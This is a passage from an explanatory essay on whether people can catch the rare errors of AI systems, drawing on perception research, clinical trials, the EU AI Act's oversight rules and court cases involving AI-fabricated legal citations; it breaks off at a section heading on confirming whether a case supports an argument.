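A doctor who makes a bad decision can explain it, apologise, lose her licence or end up in court. An AI system can write an explanation, but the explanation may not describe how the system reached its answer, and no one can punish the system in a way that matters.

Measured human error rates already include some benefits of accountability. Fear of losing a licence makes doctors more careful, for example, which lowers their measured error rate, so counting that benefit separately would count it twice. The same is true of the questions a nurse asks before acting on an order, if the rate counts only errors that remain after the nurse and doctor talk.

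Most of what remains concerns what happens after an error. The patient may want to know why it happened and may need compensation, and other patients need the hospital to prevent the next one. A hospital or developer can do much of this on the system's behalf, so how much remains depends largely on who is legally liable. Some people would still feel that something is missing if nobody had made the decision, but that complaint is not about errors.

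### A claim to a human decision

A woman facing prison might object to being sentenced by software even if it made fewer mistakes than judges do. She may think that anyone who takes away her freedom should have to listen to her first and should be capable of mercy, and a lower error rate provides neither. If she is right, the argument from fewer errors fails in cases like hers, because software should not decide them however much more accurate it is.

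European law recognises a limited form of this claim. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to.

The claim's scope is harder to settle. It seems strong for sentencing and child custody, where an official judges a person's conduct and character, but weak for mammograms, where there is a fact to find and the patient has every reason to prefer whichever reader misses fewer cancers. The claim belongs to the person affected, so a patient can waive it if she prefers the more accurate system. A hospital that refuses to let her do so isn't protecting her rights.

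A right to a human decision can also lead to more errors. Suppose judges wrongly convict three defendants in 100 and software would wrongly convict two. Insisting on judges then means one more wrongful conviction per 100 defendants. Someone might reasonably accept that risk for herself, but it is harder to accept on behalf of the extra person who goes to prison. And the right achieves nothing if the judge approves the software's recommendations without reading the file, because he has then delegated the decision anyway.

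### Is a stricter standard for machines a bias?

People hold machines to a stricter standard, sometimes to their own disadvantage. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which participants watched an algorithm, a person, both or neither make forecasts. Participants then chose whether to tie their reward to the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

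That is a bias, because many participants bet on the worse forecaster after seeing how both performed. The same researchers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, later reported a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that experts had built, and they were more willing to use the imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Giving people a little control may be worthwhile if it gets them to use a better forecaster. But the physicians in the Stanford study had complete control, and they left out many of GPT-5.4's useful suggestions.

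Jonathan Adkins, who runs the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), sees the same bias in public attitudes to driverless cars. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect these cars to be flawless but accept human drivers' crash record. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down whole programmes: the Cruise crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian.

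A strong reaction to a single error can be rational, though. Suppose the company is 90% confident that its AI system misreads one large contract in 10,000, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is $9,500 per contract, so it chooses the AI over the typical lawyer. Then the system makes exactly one error in its first 1,000 contracts. That is about four times as likely at the higher rate, so the company should raise its estimate of that rate's probability from 10% to 31%. The expected loss doubles to about $19,000 per contract, and the company should go back to the lawyer.

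The same mistake by a lawyer with a long, well-documented record would hardly change the company's estimate of her error rate. The company can reasonably react more strongly to the machine's error because it knows less about the machine. That reason weakens as the machine's record grows. After a million checked contracts, one more error should barely change the company's estimate, and abandoning the AI because of it would repeat the participants' mistake. A stricter standard is also reasonable when an AI system's errors are more severe or more correlated than a person's. But anyone who has already accounted for those differences and still demands a lower error rate from the machine needs another reason, such as that people are entitled to have a human decide.

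### Where there is no human baseline

Driving has unusually good data on human performance, but even that data has large gaps. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of American crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, were never reported to the police. Waymo adjusts the injury rate for human drivers to account for this underreporting, but says the national adjustment may not be accurate for the cities where it operates.

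Most professional work has nothing comparable. The lawyers' error rates in the table are invented because law firms don't generally publish how often they misread a clause. Lawyers also cited cases wrongly long before language models existed, and without knowing how often, nobody can say whether a chatbot makes the average brief more or less accurate.

Sometimes there is no human alternative. No team of investigators would read a million records to find ten, so an AI search should be compared with no search. That standard can be easy to meet. In the Stanford cases, every model did better than doing nothing, but a model should be compared with a doctor when the patient could have seen one.

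A company can try to measure how often its own lawyers make errors before it delegates anything. Two lawyers could independently review 300 old contracts, with a third settling disagreements. If each review took three hours, this would cost at least $720,000. The review would reveal the problem if lawyers misread a critical clause in several per cent of contracts. But if they do so once in 5,000, it would probably find no errors, and the company still wouldn't know whether the AI system was more accurate than its lawyers.

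## Can people who check AI output catch its rare errors?

The company with the acquisition contracts can have its AI system review each contract first and a lawyer check the result. Many organisations already work this way. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their output. But people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so making a system more accurate can make people worse at catching the errors that remain.

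### Errors left after checking

The residual error rate, the rate left after checking, is

e × (1 − d)

where e is the system's error rate and d is again the detection rate. Suppose a system gets 5% of clauses wrong and reviewers catch 90% of those errors. The residual rate is 0.5%. A new version gets only 0.5% of clauses wrong, but the reviewers, who now seldom find anything, catch only half of the errors. The residual rate falls to 0.25%. The system has become ten times better and the finished work only twice as good.

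If the reviewers had caught 95% of the old system's errors, the error rate after review would already have been 0.25%, and the new system would not have lowered it. If they had then caught fewer than half of the new system's errors, the finished work would have contained more errors than before.

Reviewers could easily lose interest. They found an error in every 22 clauses with the old system, but with the new one they find an error in every 400, which takes 33 hours at five minutes a clause. The detection rates in this example are invented, though, and if reviewers kept catching 90% of errors, the error rate after review would fall to 0.05%.

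### Rare targets in photographs and scans

The best evidence that people miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer comes from image searches. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

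Experts doing their normal work also miss things more often when those things are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening work over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but couldn't tell which cases were planted, and cancers still made up only about 1% of what they saw. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

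The laboratory and the clinic differed in other ways too, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed real patients depended on them. The sample is small, so missing 15 cancers out of 50 is consistent with a true miss rate from about 18% to 45%.

People seem more likely to miss a target when its kind is rare, as well as when targets of any kind are rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who is good at catching an AI system's usual mistakes may therefore still miss its unusual ones.

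As targets become rarer, people miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, attributes much of this to people wanting more evidence before they report a target. That is often sensible, because an ambiguous smudge on a scan is less likely to be cancer when cancer is rare, but it is a poor choice when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. People also seem to stop searching sooner when targets are rare.

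Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, offered a more hopeful explanation for missed rare targets: people who keep pressing the "nothing there" button get into a rhythm and press it too quickly. Many of the misses disappear when people can correct their last response. But *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites later work in which corrections helped only marginally when the search was hard. The chance to correct an answer would likewise do little for a lawyer who misreads a difficult clause.

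### Supervising a machine

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in factories and cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. They also get less practice at the work as the machine becomes more reliable, so they lose the skill they need in an emergency.

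Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed later research in 2010 and distinguished complacency, which is monitoring a machine too little, from automation bias, which is giving its output too much weight. Complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention. Experts showed both problems, and neither practice nor instructions reliably removed them. A junior lawyer who checks AI contract reviews between phone calls is in a similar position to the operators in these studies. If she has never reviewed a contract from scratch, she also may not know what a good review looks like.

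### From scans to text

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists the kinds of search in which people miss rare targets, including searches involving letters, driving hazards, baggage and skin lesions. None of these tasks is much like judging whether a paragraph is true.

A good reader can see a tumour in a scan, but an invented legal case often looks exactly like a real one on the page. Whether invented cases are rare or common, a lawyer who looks up every citation will find them, and one who only reads the brief will probably miss them. The rarity of errors in text therefore seems likely to matter mainly by affecting whether people look anything up.

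*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) offers a little evidence that people check AI output more after they have seen it fail. It surveyed 380 law students in India, who rated how often they verified AI citations by hand on a five-point scale. Students who had encountered fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2, and students who had never encountered one averaged 2.8. If encountering fabrications makes people check, a system that produces fewer of them will have less careful users. But the survey was conducted only once, and students who check more will also find more fabrications.

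Skipping the check can even be reasonable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example where checking a whole document takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. A full check saves time only if more than 4.5% of documents contain an error. At an error rate of 0.5%, skipping the check loses an average of three minutes per document. For a $50 million contract, checking would be worthwhile even at a tiny error rate, but a reviewer may still skip it, because she spends the 27 minutes herself while her client bears most of the loss.

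Rarity can also make people flag too much. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts missed targets with a second effect, in which people broaden what they count as a target as clear examples become scarce. A partner who no longer finds invented cases in AI-drafted briefs might start to mark acceptable arguments as errors. So the image experiments give good reason to expect lower detection in text, but they don't show how much lower it will be.

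### Experiments with language models

Most experiments with language models show people far more errors than a good system would make. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received advice without errors, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

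Physicians' diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% with sound advice from ChatGPT and 73.3% with faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial is good evidence that bad advice harms trained doctors' decisions, but only indirect evidence about rare errors, because advice that is wrong half the time gives an attentive doctor many chances to become suspicious. A doctor whose system errs once in 200 cases gets almost none, so she could well miss a larger share of the errors. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the faulty advice was worse than no advice.

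Sources help people accept correct answers, but they can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

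The physicians were right and the system was wrong in 48 decisions. They kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 where they saw no support for the system's answer in its sources, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought a source supported it. These numbers are small, and questions with convincing sources may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is worrying for the broken-stair case, where a lawyer who checks a real precedent that the chatbot has misused would find a genuine judgment and a plausible reason to agree.

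In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. If the overall rates held for a system that errs once in 200 ratings, only about 2% of the experts' objections would be right. Experts who kept finding that their objections were wrong would have good reason to stop raising them.

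Checking an AI agent's work seems no easier. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with defects that caused no visible failure. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a redesigned display of an agent's steps that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

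### When checking makes the result worse

The formula for residual errors assumes that a reviewer never spoils a correct answer. If she changes a share f of the system's correct answers to wrong ones, the final error rate is

e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

If an AI system gets 0.5% of answers wrong and a reviewer catches half of those errors, checking reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly changes fewer than about one in 400 correct answers. Above that rate, checking can still do more good than harm if the errors she catches are worse than the ones she introduces.

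The dermatology study shows how this can happen. Its counts imply that the AI system was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those, a detection rate of about a third. But they ended with the wrong answer in 67 decisions where the system was right, mostly because they stuck to their own first answer. With the system's help, they made 128 errors, fewer than the 215 they made alone but more than the 92 they would have made by accepting all of its answers.

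Studies on other subjects have found the same pattern. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an experiment in which people tried to detect lies with help from a model that was 90% accurate. They were right 76% of the time because they overruled the model too often. The paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that combining people with AI tends to help when the people are better at the task and to hurt when the AI is better.

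Newer medical trials are mostly consistent with these findings. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors consulted an AI system either before or after forming their own opinion. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional references, but doctors working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

In most of these studies, people answered questions with help, which is a little different from checking someone else's answer. The cases were also already written up, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to find out what is wrong by talking to and examining the patient. An AI system that beats doctors on written cases may still need them to gather the facts.

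One trial comes closer to testing whether people catch rare errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help, and the prediction on their screen was wrong in only 120 of them, or 2.3%. In 477 cases, a pathologist who had been wrong without the AI was right with it. Even if the pathologists had followed all 120 wrong predictions, the AI would have corrected about four times as many diagnoses as it spoiled. But the pathologists appear to have been right in only about 91% of cases, while the AI's predictions were right in almost 98%, so they would have gained more by trusting it more.

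A hospital may care most about a few catastrophic errors, so a pathologist who catches those in an AI's diagnoses could be worth keeping even if she lowers average accuracy. But the hospital would need to measure the errors she introduces as well as the ones she catches.

### The verification-value paradox

Good checking also takes time, and Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that for lawyers it takes most of the time that AI saves. The net value of a tool, in hours, is

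time saved − time spent checking

Lawyers have duties of honesty to the court, so they must verify what they file. Yuvaraj concludes that AI's net value to them is often negligible. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes his premise that verification matters more as the output becomes more important.

Suppose the tenant's lawyer would need 40 hours to write a brief with 60 citations, spending half an hour reading each case and ten hours drafting. A chatbot writes it in minutes. The table shows how much time she saves as she adds more checks.

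| What she checks | Hours spent checking | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40 |
| Each case exists (1 minute each) | 1 | 39 |
| Each quotation is also accurate (5 more minutes) | 6 | 34 |
| Each case also supports the argument (30 more minutes) | 36 | 4 |

The last check uses up nearly all the time saved, but it is hard to skip because misused cases are the errors most likely to remain once a chatbot can search the web. If the chatbot hallucinated a tenth as often, the lawyer would have fewer errors to correct, but a full check would still take her 36 hours because she wouldn't know in advance which citations were false.

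Yuvaraj's conclusion depends on how much checking a task needs, which he hasn't measured, and he calls it a hypothesis in University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply, criticizes the lack of new evidence and points out that firms adopt AI for gains on parts of a legal matter. A firm that doesn't trust a chatbot with legal research can still use it to put documents in date order.

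### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

The paradox hardly applies to tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to find. A computer can take years to find the two large prime factors of a number, but it can check them quickly by multiplying them. A programmer can look up a package name in a registry in seconds, and software can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language.

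Catalini and colleagues argue that chatbots and image generators were among the first successful AI products because their output is easy to check. People can judge a picture at a glance, for example, which takes little effort relative to the picture's value. Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become harder for longer and more complex tasks, especially when the results take a long time to appear or only a few experts can judge them. A misread clause in an acquisition contract has both problems.

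Checking for omissions also takes a lot of work. A doctor can verify each statement in an AI treatment plan by looking it up, but to notice a missing test she has to work out what the plan should have included, which is most of the work of writing one. Most of the potentially severe errors in the Stanford study of medical advice were omissions, so a doctor who checked only what the system wrote would miss much of the danger.

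Even quick checks can take too much time when there are many of them. If AI triples the number of code changes a team produces, the team needs three times as many reviewers or must give each change a third of the attention. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) gives an example from cURL, an open-source program for transferring data. In 2025, about 20% of the security reports cURL received were AI-generated, and the share of all reports that described a real vulnerability fell to roughly 5%. If each report took an hour to check, the maintainers would spend about 20 hours to find one real vulnerability.

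Cao also cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. At least 50 contained fabricated citations, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Any reviewer could have found the fabrications by looking up the references. But reviewers read papers mainly to judge the ideas, and looking up every reference would take a great deal of unpaid time.

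Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push organisations that are short of reviewers to use AI output unchecked, which would let hidden errors build up.

### Human oversight as a justification

Laws often respond to AI errors by requiring human oversight, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such rules can do harm. People mostly can't provide the oversight the rules expect, but the rules make it easier for an agency to defend a flawed tool by pointing to the official who reviews each decision. When something goes wrong, that official may take the blame for a tool she didn't choose and couldn't reliably correct.

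Suppose a benefits agency has a tool that wrongly rejects 5% of applicants, which everyone agrees is too many. The agency adds a human reviewer and launches the tool. If she catches 44% of the errors, as the experts who checked the video ratings did, the agency still wrongly rejects 2.8% of applicants. Applicants are better off than with the tool alone, but they may be worse off than if the agency had never launched it.

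Green's argument is therefore strongest when a tool is approved because of the promise of oversight, and weaker when the tool would be acceptable even without a reviewer. He proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using it and produce evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The benefits agency could test how many wrong rejections its reviewers catch, then ask whether 2.8% is acceptable.

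### How to catch more errors

The most direct way to measure how often reviewers catch errors is to plant some. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could routinely audit their readers with planted mammograms. A law firm could do the same with false citations. If reviewers catch about half of them, the firm could estimate the detection rate to within roughly ten percentage points by planting 100. It would need to plant them slowly, since a sudden run of errors would put reviewers on guard, and remove every one before a brief went to court.

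It is less clear whether planted errors make people better at checking. Wolfe reports that most of the remedies he and his colleagues tried in the laboratory failed. A burst of practice did help people detect more targets, even after targets became rare again. During the practice, targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this practice also increased false alarms. In mammography, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases was no better for catching cancers than having two people screen each scan.

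Warnings about particular answers may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 physicians, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases. As in the earlier trial, half of the advice contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three different language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The lights might help less with a system that is rarely wrong, because its remaining errors may be ones that other models also miss.

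A more reliable approach is to have a person decide before she sees the AI system's answer. Suppose a lawyer misreads 5% of clauses and the system misreads 0.5%. If their errors are independent and a third person correctly settles every disagreement, at most one clause in 4,000 ends up wrong, compared with one in 400 when reviewers check the system's answers and catch half of its errors. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a badly drafted clause can mislead both the lawyer and the system. This approach also saves the lawyer no time. The firm should also keep her from revising her answer once she sees the system's, because the dermatologists also answered first and still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

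Few organisations can do everything twice, so most will have to choose which outputs to check carefully. This can reduce the workload considerably. Wang and colleagues describe two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's outputs but only 29.6% of the other's.

Reviewers may still do badly on the cases they receive. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. People who saw the model's answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. It would be better to give reviewers such questions without the model's answer. Someone would also need to check a random sample of the remaining output, because the system won't send reviewers the errors it makes with high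 confidence.

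## How well has human checking worked in the courts?

Court filings show how well people check AI output in real work, rather than in exercises with planted errors. If people reliably catch AI errors anywhere, they should do so in court, because anyone with the right database can look up a cited case, lawyers have a professional duty to do so, and their opponents gain by exposing a false citation. When a check fails, the judge often explains how in a published ruling.

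A party that finds errors in its opponent's filings can recover the cost of finding them. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a case in which the court made the plaintiff's lawyers pay for the time the defendant's lawyers spent identifying fabricated citations and asking for sanctions. In another case, a lawyer tried to withdraw a faulty motion after the other side pointed out its defects, but the court still awarded the other side its fees.

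The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, called this the first high-profile incident of its kind in the federal courts, in an order fining another lawyer $2,500 for filing an AI-drafted brief without verifying it.

### What the number of cases can't show

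Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of these cases. Sugar (2026), in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*, gives the total as 1,870 on 11 August 2026. By 10 October it was 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a software vendor. The database therefore grew by about five cases a day between those dates.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. In each one, therefore, a check failed before filing and a later check worked. The list leaves out errors that lawyers catch before filing and errors that nobody notices. The Straits Times points out in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that the list can't be definitive, because the public also contributes cases.

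The same total could result from excellent or terrible checking. Suppose chatbots put false citations into 100,000 draft filings. If the filers caught 97% of these drafts and the courts caught 70% of the rest, the database would contain 2,100 cases. It would also contain 2,100 if the filers caught only half and the courts caught about 4% of the rest.

Growth in the database is hard to interpret for the same reason. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. But people are also using AI much more. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which a detector flagged about 1% as containing AI-written text in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. The number of cases could therefore have risen even if lawyers became more careful.

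The kinds of errors that courts find suggest that they miss many others. LawDistrict, an online legal-document service, analysed 3,609 documented errors, and Legal Reader reports that 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. When Fan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with web search on research questions, unsupported claims were about four times as common as false references. Legal filings may well be different, and many of the people in the database probably used chatbots without search. Still, invented cases are probably the most common error in the database partly because they are the easiest to prove.

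A better way to measure undetected errors would be to take a random sample of filed briefs and look up every case they cite. That would show how often invented cases get through, but finding real cases that were misused would require someone to read them all.

### Flycatcher: three AI reviews and no human check

In June 2025 the lawyer for Affable Avenue asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a trademark suit by Flycatcher, a toy company (*Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC*). Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist, and Judge Failla tried to find out how this had happened.

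The lawyer had given up a research subscription because of its cost. He could have used the main commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at a bar association library, but told Judge Failla he hadn't had time. He found cases through Google and an AI-assisted research tool, then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He also suggested that the AI review had introduced the errors, but Failla found that account incoherent and concluded that he had used AI to generate the citations and had never properly verified them.

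If each of the three reviews had independently caught 80% of the invented cases, fewer than one in 100 would have survived all three, and the 14 that did would imply about 1,750 invented cases in the first draft. So the reviews must have been much weaker than that or missed the same cases, and no one actually checked whether the cases were real.

Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, found the errors within two days. He listed at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words quoted from them. MacMull was not opposing the motion, since his own client was also asking the court to dismiss the complaint.

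Affable's lawyer still did not check his work after he was caught. When Failla ordered him to explain himself, his response attributed a quotation to *Mata* that came from an article about *Mata*. The court found the article with a Google search. He then submitted a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. To defend the citation, he sent a screenshot of search results listing a real case with almost the same name. But that case had a different citation and was about credit reporting, not the New York business law he was discussing.

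On 5 February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on the merits of its defence. Both the sanction and the case were extreme. She stressed that she did not object to lawyers using AI, and that she was punishing repeated failures to verify and a refusal to come clean. But the sanction for the lawyer's conduct fell on his client. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) says that Affable's remaining remedy is presumably to sue him for malpractice.

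In October Failla also ordered the lawyer to pay MacMull's side $38,877.59, according to the National Law Review (2026). The lawyer had argued that MacMull's work was unnecessary, but Failla replied that courts depend on lawyers to report faulty citations. The figures imply that MacMull claimed about 73 hours at $575 an hour, including the time he spent seeking the fees. Looking up all 60 cases before filing would have taken an hour, at a minute per case.

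### Sullivan & Cromwell: a policy and a review

Checking can also fail at a firm with far more resources. On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious law firms, filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Opposing firm Boies Schiller Flexner found that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code and cited a case that did not exist, Legal Cheek reports. On 18 April a Sullivan & Cromwell partner apologised to the judge in a letter. He had already phoned Boies Schiller to thank them and apologise, according to the Insurance Journal (2026).

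Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counts about 40 corrections to the motion and related documents, though some of them fix ordinary human mistakes. Sullivan & Cromwell's AI policy required lawyers to complete training and verify everything, but whoever prepared the motion didn't follow it. The firm's separate citation review also missed the hallucinations.

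The failure of the review is more informative than the breach of policy, because a second check is supposed to catch the mistakes of people who skip the first. The review also missed errors that seem to have been human, so unfamiliarity with AI mistakes can't fully explain the failure. Anyone who tried to open every cited case would have found that one didn't exist. The two safeguards may also have weakened each other, if the author expected the reviewers to find any errors and the reviewers assumed that the author had followed the policy.

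After Boies Schiller's warning, Sullivan & Cromwell reviewed all its filings in the case again. It found some clerical mistakes but no more errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. The firm evidently had people who could do the checking. Williams describes a similar failure in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, where a lawyer filed hallucinations even though his firm's written policy required independent verification. Williams complains that such policies require people to verify AI output without specifying how much checking is enough.

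In a Louisiana case reported by The Straits Times, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a lawyer's AI-written draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. A human check offers little protection if an AI system rewrites the document afterwards.

Outsiders found the errors in all three of these cases, but this doesn't prove that outsiders are better at checking than the firms. The public never hears about the errors that a firm catches in its own review, or about those that both the firm and its opponent miss. Opponents also have less reason to look when less is at stake. A major firm will examine a motion in a large fraud case closely, but a landlord's lawyer may not look up every citation in a dispute over a $500 deposit.

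### When the court makes the error

A ruling that contains false citations can take effect at once, whereas the other side and the judge have a chance to catch false citations in a brief. In 2025 Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law that restricted teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion in public schools. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that his order cited a nonexistent appeals decision, misidentified the parties, misquoted the legislation and attributed declarations to people who did not exist.

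Wingate's court acknowledged that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and that the draft should never have gone on the docket. The court's own review before it issued the order had therefore failed. The court called the errors clerical and maintained that they hadn't affected its main legal reasoning. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit disagreed. It overturned the later injunction and sent the case to a different judge, because an objective observer might doubt that the proceedings had been impartial.

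An Oklahoma state judge admitted that one of his rulings contained two fictitious citations. He told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research. Other judges could make the same mistake. In a survey that Williams cites, 30% of the 112 federal judges who responded had used AI for legal research.

These errors came to light because someone noticed them and had a reason to complain. The losing side in a major constitutional case can afford to examine every line of an order and appeal it, but a tenant who loses her home in a ten-minute hearing may not have the money or time to do the same.

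### Software that checks citations

Software could make checking cheaper for everyone. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) first tested whether better models would make checking unnecessary. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 cases the models cited. About a quarter of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The share fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. Models released in 2026 may do better, but newer models haven't always been more accurate.

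The researchers then built a test for citation checkers. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided, only 42 of which were correct. They tested AI agents on 390 of these items and let the agents search a legal database and the web, usually for up to 30 steps.

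GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its warnings were right. Without search tools, it found 58.2% of the errors. Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its warnings were right. A lawyer about to file one important brief might prefer GPT-5 because she can tolerate a few false alarms, while a court clerk screening hundreds of briefs might prefer Claude Code.

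On real briefs, where false citations are rarer than in the test, a larger share of the warnings from both would be false alarms. About a quarter of the test citations were false. If only 2% were false and Claude Code wrongly flagged sound citations at the same rate as in the test, roughly one in six of its warnings would be right.

Some of the agents' apparent false alarms were real errors. The agents found more than ten citation typos in the original briefs that the lawyers who wrote and checked them had missed. This is evidence that human checking was imperfect before language models arrived, but we can't calculate a human error rate from it because nobody searched the briefs systematically. A typo in the citation of a real case is also much less serious than an invented case. However, Liu and colleagues point to a 2009 ruling from Puerto Rico that discusses a made-up citation, so invented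 citations also predate language models.

The agents' biggest problem was often access to information. CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions, returned nothing for 132 sound citations in the test. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds. Free databases also often lack the official page numbers, and without them even a better model couldn't confirm a page reference. This helps explain why GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of wrong page references, although it caught 95.2% of altered quotations.

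### Why it is harder to confirm that a case supports the argument

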